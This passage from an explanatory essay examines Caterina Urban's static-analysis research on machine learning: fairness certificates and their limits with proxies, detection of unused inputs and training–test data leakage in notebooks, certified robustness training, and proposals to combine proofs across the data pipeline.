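A figure of 100% means that Libra reached a verdict everywhere, but that verdict can be that the network is biased. With the slide's weights, the altitude property is false over the full ranges. The network predicts an overrun only for the small set of inputs described in the previous section, and lowering the altitude alone is enough to move an input out of that set. The property holds if the altitude range stops at 0.998, so the restriction to "a certain range" is essential.

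Within that slightly smaller range, however, this version of the network never predicts an overrun. The altitude property holds for the same reason that a constant classifier is robust: the output never changes. An engineer would need a separate property to show that the network predicts an overrun when the runway is too short.

### What the formula leaves open

The altitude property has nothing to do with fairness, but its formula is the same as for age and credit. In the 2025 slides, Urban uses a third name, global prediction stability, which describes what the analysis proves without making a moral claim. The new name need not mean that she has moved away from fairness, since she still writes of dependency fairness in her habilitation of the same year, even for the Airbus network. She also calls the analysis valuable for assessing fairness in the context of the EU's AI Act, which the European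 Commission proposed in April 2021, though this is a weaker claim than saying that a certificate would satisfy the law.

The slides also list "specification predicates for machine learning models" as future work. Urban does not say there whether fairness itself can be specified, and neither the new name nor the research plan makes her view clear.

Proxies are the most familiar difficulty. If a lender deletes race from the inputs, the network automatically satisfies dependency fairness for race. Urban and colleagues warn that deletion is not enough, because the network may use an applicant's ZIP code as a proxy for race. They let the user treat the ZIP code as sensitive too, guided by a separate study of which features correlate with race.

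This works for proxies that the user knows about and is willing to give up. Income may correlate with race, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan, and a network that is fair with respect to income cannot use it. If the user marks every input as sensitive, only a constant classifier passes.

Proxies also undermine the claim that dependency fairness is stronger than group fairness. Suppose a lender decides by ZIP code alone, and 80% of one group but 30% of another live in approved areas. Changing an applicant's group doesn't change the decision, so dependency fairness holds for group membership, even though the approval rates are 80% and 30%. Dependency fairness does guarantee equal approval rates when the sensitive feature is statistically independent of the other inputs. This is true under the uniform distribution that Libra assumes by default, but rarely in real populations.

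Equal group rates don't guarantee dependency fairness either. A lender that approved only men under 40 and women over 40 could approve half of each sex, even though changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) states more generally that group statistics give no guarantee to individuals.

The group criteria also conflict with one another. Suppose a model flags people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 100, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In both groups the model catches 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The people wrongly flagged make up 20% of the 50 in the first group who will not reoffend, but only 5% of the 80 in the second. When groups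 reoffend at different rates, all three rates can be equal across the groups only in special cases, such as when the model never flags anyone wrongly.

Dependency fairness is still attainable despite this result, since a network can always ignore group membership. But outside those special cases, such a network still fails at least one of the three group criteria. A proof of dependency fairness doesn't help decide whether that failure is acceptable, so someone has to choose the criterion before the analysis starts.

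The definition also compares people who could not exist. If only age may change, it compares a 50-year-old who has 25 years of work experience with a 20-year-old who has the same 25 years, and Libra would report bias if the network treated the two differently. A certificate of fairness is still valid, because a proof that covers impossible pairs also covers the possible ones. Reports of bias are less reliable, and the percentage of bias counts impossible applicants like any others unless the user supplies a more realistic distribution.

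A tool could remove many of these pairs. The rule that age must exceed years of work by at least 16 is a linear constraint, so the polyhedra could include it before the analysis drops age. This would extend the published method, which assumes that every value of the sensitive feature is possible in every region.

Even then, the analysis would compare the 50-year-old only with people of other ages who have also worked for 25 years. Comparing her with herself at 30 would require a causal model of how work history changes with age, which dependency fairness does not use.

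## Why she wants the data and training code verified too

The proofs in the earlier sections all start from a trained network. By then a team has collected data, cleaned it, turned it into columns of numbers and run a training program on it. These steps and the network's later deployment make up the machine learning pipeline. Urban and Miné argue that the entire pipeline must be verified before machine learning can be used safely in safety-critical applications. In 2021 they judged the field still far from able to do this, and nearly all the methods in their survey dealt with trained models.

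They consider data preparation the most fragile part, because its code relies on unstated assumptions about the data. Developers often test this code poorly because they see it as glue code that they will run only once. Training concerns them because critical software has to be predictable and traceable, and training is highly non-deterministic. Training programs usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. Nobody can trace a single weight to the requirement it implements, as an inspector can with a line of aircraft code.

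Calling verification of the whole pipeline "necessary" is too strong for some properties. A proof that altitude never changes the overrun warning holds however the network was trained, even if its developers made mistakes with the training data. For such properties, it is enough to verify the network and the code that converts sensor readings into its inputs. The case for verifying the whole pipeline is stronger when nobody can define the property formally. No formula defines a picture of an 8, so developers judge whether a network recognises one by its score on test data, and faulty data preparation code can make that score meaningless.

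### Mistakes that cause no crash

In her talk *Static Analysis for Data Science*, Urban warns that programming errors can go unnoticed when they don't cause a failure. She gives the examples of 16,000 coronavirus cases that went missing in the UK in 2020 after a spreadsheet reached its size limit, and of human genes that scientists renamed to stop Excel from reading the names as dates.

The survey cites a critique of the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who had linked public debt above 90% of national income to much lower growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five of the 20 countries. Together with choices about which data to include and how to weight them, this error had changed average growth in the high-debt group from 2.2% to −0.1%. The error was easy to miss because the spreadsheet didn't crash and −0.1% is a plausible growth rate.

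The five countries were input data that the calculation never used. Urban developed an analysis for this kind of mistake with Peter Müller in 2018, her first step towards tools for data scientists. Write σ for one run of a program, σ₀(i) for the value of input i at the start of that run, and out(σ) for its outcome, which is either a final result or the fact that the program never stops. The program uses input i if

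∃σ, v: σ₀(i) ≠ v ∧ ∀σ′: (σ′₀(i) = v ∧ σ′₀(j) = σ₀(j) for all j ≠ i) ⇒ out(σ′) ≠ out(σ)

In words, some outcome becomes impossible when the input takes a certain value and the other inputs stay the same.

The definition is more complicated than comparing two runs because programs can behave randomly. Suppose a program reads x, ignores it and prints the result of a coin toss. Two runs with different values of x may print different results, even though x doesn't affect the toss. Under Urban's definition x is unused, because heads and tails are both possible whatever x is. A trained network always stops and gives the same answer to the same input, so the definition reduces to comparing two runs. Dependency fairness is this special case, with the sensitive feature as the unused input.

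A sound analysis lists the inputs that may affect a program's outcome. The list may include inputs that have no effect, but it never omits one that does, so any input missing from it is certainly unused. A developer would want that result for age in a credit network, but for a country in a growth study it would reveal a bug. Even if no inputs are missing from the list, the program may still ignore some of its data or use it wrongly.

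Urban implemented the analysis for Python programs in a tool called Lyra. A later version, the subject of Denis Mazzucato's doctoral thesis, measures how much an input affects a program's behaviour. Mazzucato, Urban and others used it to prove that an attacker cannot learn secrets from the running time of S2N-Bignum, a real cryptographic library.

Preparation code can also fail because the data is not what the programmer expected. Urban and Miné want analysers to infer these expectations from the code, so that other tools can help clean the data, perhaps by generating cleaning code that is provably safe. *Static Analysis of Data Transformations in Jupyter Notebooks* describes a step towards this, an analysis that collects all the transformations a program applies to its data into one graph and infers from it what shape the tables must have. Data with the right shape can still be wrong, for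 example if a column gives amounts in cents when the code expects euros.

### Leakage between training and test data

Developers hold back some of their data to test the trained model. Data leakage occurs when the training and test data depend on each other, and it usually makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the training values are 1, 3 and 5, the test value is 9, and a script rescales all four together so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The table shows how changing only the test value affects the training data.

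| Test value | Training data, scaled with the test value | Scaled test value | Training data, scaled after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 17 | 0, 0.125, 0.25 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

If the script scales the training and test data together, the training value 5 becomes 0.5 or 0.25 depending on a test value that should not affect training. Splitting the data before scaling it removes this dependence.

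Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban (2024) turn this into a formal property in *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis*. Changing one row of the input must never change both the training data and the test data. In the table, replacing 9 with 4 changes both, so the script that scales first violates the property. Their analysis tracks which source rows each table may depend on, and whether an operation such as scaling has mixed information from different rows. It then checks that the training and test data come from separate, unmixed sources.

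The extended version, *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025), adds an example that is easier to overlook. A script creates a column that marks whether each loan is above the average amount before splitting the data into training and test sets. The average includes the test rows, so the new column carries information about them into training.

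Data scientists mostly write such code in notebooks, documents made of short pieces of code that they run one at a time. The researchers tried their analysis on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. It found 25 real leaks and raised two false alarms, a precision of 93%. It found 60% more leaks than an earlier analysis in the same framework, NBLyzer, which had no such formal basis. The researchers report that the new analysis is fast enough for interactive use, so a data scientist can get a warning before training starts. Existing methods mostly look for leaks after a suspiciously good result, so they miss leaks that produce a reasonable one.

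Other researchers have built a leak detector. *Data Leakage in Notebooks (2022)* reports that leakage is common across different types of public notebooks and often follows code paths that are tedious or difficult to trace by hand.

Read literally, the formal property is stricter than good practice requires. Data scientists usually scale both the training and test data using the training data's minimum and maximum. In the example, the test value 9 becomes (9 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 2. If the training value 5 changes to 7, the scaled training data changes and the test value becomes 1.33. This counts as leakage because the training and test data have both changed, but it does not inflate the accuracy figure, since the deployed model will scale new data in the same way. The papers' example scales the training and test data separately, which is of little use for a model that receives one applicant at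 a time. The tool is probably more lenient than the definition, since it raised only two false alarms.

The soundness proof also depends on how the analysis treats library functions. The proof covers a small language in which a function applied to a table is either a normalisation or "other", so for a real notebook someone has to put each library function in the right class. At a seminar Urban co-organised at Schloss Dagstuhl in October 2025, Patrick Cousot listed the lack of precise library specifications among the problems that static analysis has hardly solved (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, 2025, *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*).

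The leaks outside the property are more serious. Group leakage occurs when records about the same person or group, such as two X-rays of one patient, end up in both the training and test data. Target leakage occurs when a column reveals the answer, such as a prescription for the disease that the model should predict. Urban and colleagues leave both to future work, which would need an analysis of correlations in the data. They motivate the paper with harm from leakage in child welfare and healthcare, but they cite the same studies for these cases as for group and target leakage, so their tool may not have prevented those harms.

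An analysis of the code also cannot establish that the data is good. A script can split its data perfectly even if every photograph shows a sunny day or a tenth of the labels are wrong. Urban's talk lists mislabelled data among the faults of data preparation, along with duplicated, wrongly converted and accidentally unused data. A usage analysis addresses unused data, but it cannot distinguish a wrong label that the script uses from a right one.

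Urban has also worked on Pyra, a tool with a wider range of checks and more modest guarantees, which Greta Dolcetti presented at the Dagstuhl seminar. Pyra is a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. It uses abstract interpretation to work out what kind of data each variable holds, without users having to add anything to their scripts. Its 16 checks cover misleading charts, misleading results (including leakage), obstacles to reproducing a result and general slips. One check looks for missing random seeds. Fixing the seed makes a program's random choices repeatable, which removes one source of the non-determinism that worries Urban and Miné. A warning from Pyra points to a questionable habit, but the result may still be correct.

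### Training with bounds

The survey found formal work on only one aspect of training, which is making networks robust to small changes in their inputs. Ideally, the training program would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest error anywhere in the box around each training example. Computing this exactly takes too long, so methods use a bound on one side or the other:

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from an over-approximation

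Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. It searches each box for an input the network misclassifies and trains on that input, but a better attack may still succeed. Certified training minimises the right-hand side, often with interval analysis. If this bound is small enough, no attack within the box can succeed.

The two-input lecture network from the first section can illustrate the bounds. Its first output exceeds its second by at least 3 over the whole input square. A standard loss function for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is this margin, so the worst-case loss is 0.049. An attack that tried only the centre of the square would find a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007. For the upper bound, certified training applies intervals to the difference between the outputs, which is 0.5c + 0.5d − 6. Since c is at least 17 and d at least 0, the margin is at least 2.5 and the loss at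 most 0.079. (The false alarm in the first section came from bounding the two outputs separately, so here intervals alone are enough for a proof.)

Intervals are usually much looser in larger networks, and training that has to keep them tight rules out weights that would have given better predictions. Urban and Miné report that certified training gives significantly lower accuracy than adversarial training. They also describe how Balunović and Vechev combined the two. For changes of up to 2/255 per input, the combination achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

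In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), De Palma, Durand, Urban and colleagues examine whether certified training also helps against actual attacks. The least computationally demanding form of adversarial training uses a single-step attack, and it can fail abruptly. The network still resists that attack, but its robustness to multi-step attacks falls to about 0%. A certified method called Exp-IBP prevented this collapse when the researchers tuned it for that purpose. In some settings it matched or beat training with five-step attacks, although it used only single-step ones. With shallower networks and longer training, pure interval training beat a ten-step baseline for large changes to CIFAR-10 images.

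De Palma and colleagues also propose ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that takes one network evaluation to compute and can prevent the collapse too. Even so, they describe a wide gap on popular image benchmarks between the best networks' robustness under attack and the robustness that anyone can certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) is one example of continuing work on better certified networks.

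These methods change what the training program minimises, but they don't verify its code, and the developer still has to verify the finished network. Urban and Miné had asked for more, including proofs about how a model's behaviour develops during training and constraints on training that guarantee a property of the result. Urban presents her own work on training as a way to use static analysis to help machine learning researchers with practical goals, such as making models smaller and more resistant to attacks.

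### Connecting the proofs

Avionics engineers can chain Astrée, Frama-C and CompCert because each tool proves something that another assumes. A proof that a script has no leakage and a proof that a network is fair cannot be chained this way, because neither proves anything that the other assumes.

A lender's script might replace age with a column called "retired", which is true from 65 onwards. The network would then have no age input, so a fairness analysis of the network alone couldn't vary age. But the script and network together might still treat applicants aged 64 and 65 differently.

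For such cases, Urban proposes in the slides for her 2025 defence that a usage analysis of the preparation code identify which of the network's inputs depend on sensitive data. A fairness analysis would then check whether the network's decision depends on those inputs. In the example, the usage analysis would mark "retired" as sensitive. If the network's decision never depends on any marked column, the whole system's decision cannot depend on age. The usage analysis might mark too many columns, but this would only make the proof harder.

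The combination would also make the analysis consider impossible people again. If the script computes both "retired" and an age group, the fairness analysis would vary them separately and might report bias against retired applicants under 30. A usage analysis also can find only the proxies that the code computes. When an applicant types in a ZIP code, the script doesn't derive it from race, so the analysis can't trace a connection between them, however strong the correlation.

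The proposal is part of a research agenda that also includes compositional verification, which combines proofs about parts into a proof about the whole, and ways to handle components that different teams develop and change independently. The Dagstuhl seminar brought together 36 researchers and included talks on data science programs and machine learning. According to Ferrara and colleagues, the participants chose four open problems, which were how to standardise the components and interfaces of analysers, explain their results, combine analysers with large language models, and use them earlier in software development. None of these is specific to the machine learning pipeline, though standard interfaces would make it easier to pass the result of a usage analysis to a fairness analysis.
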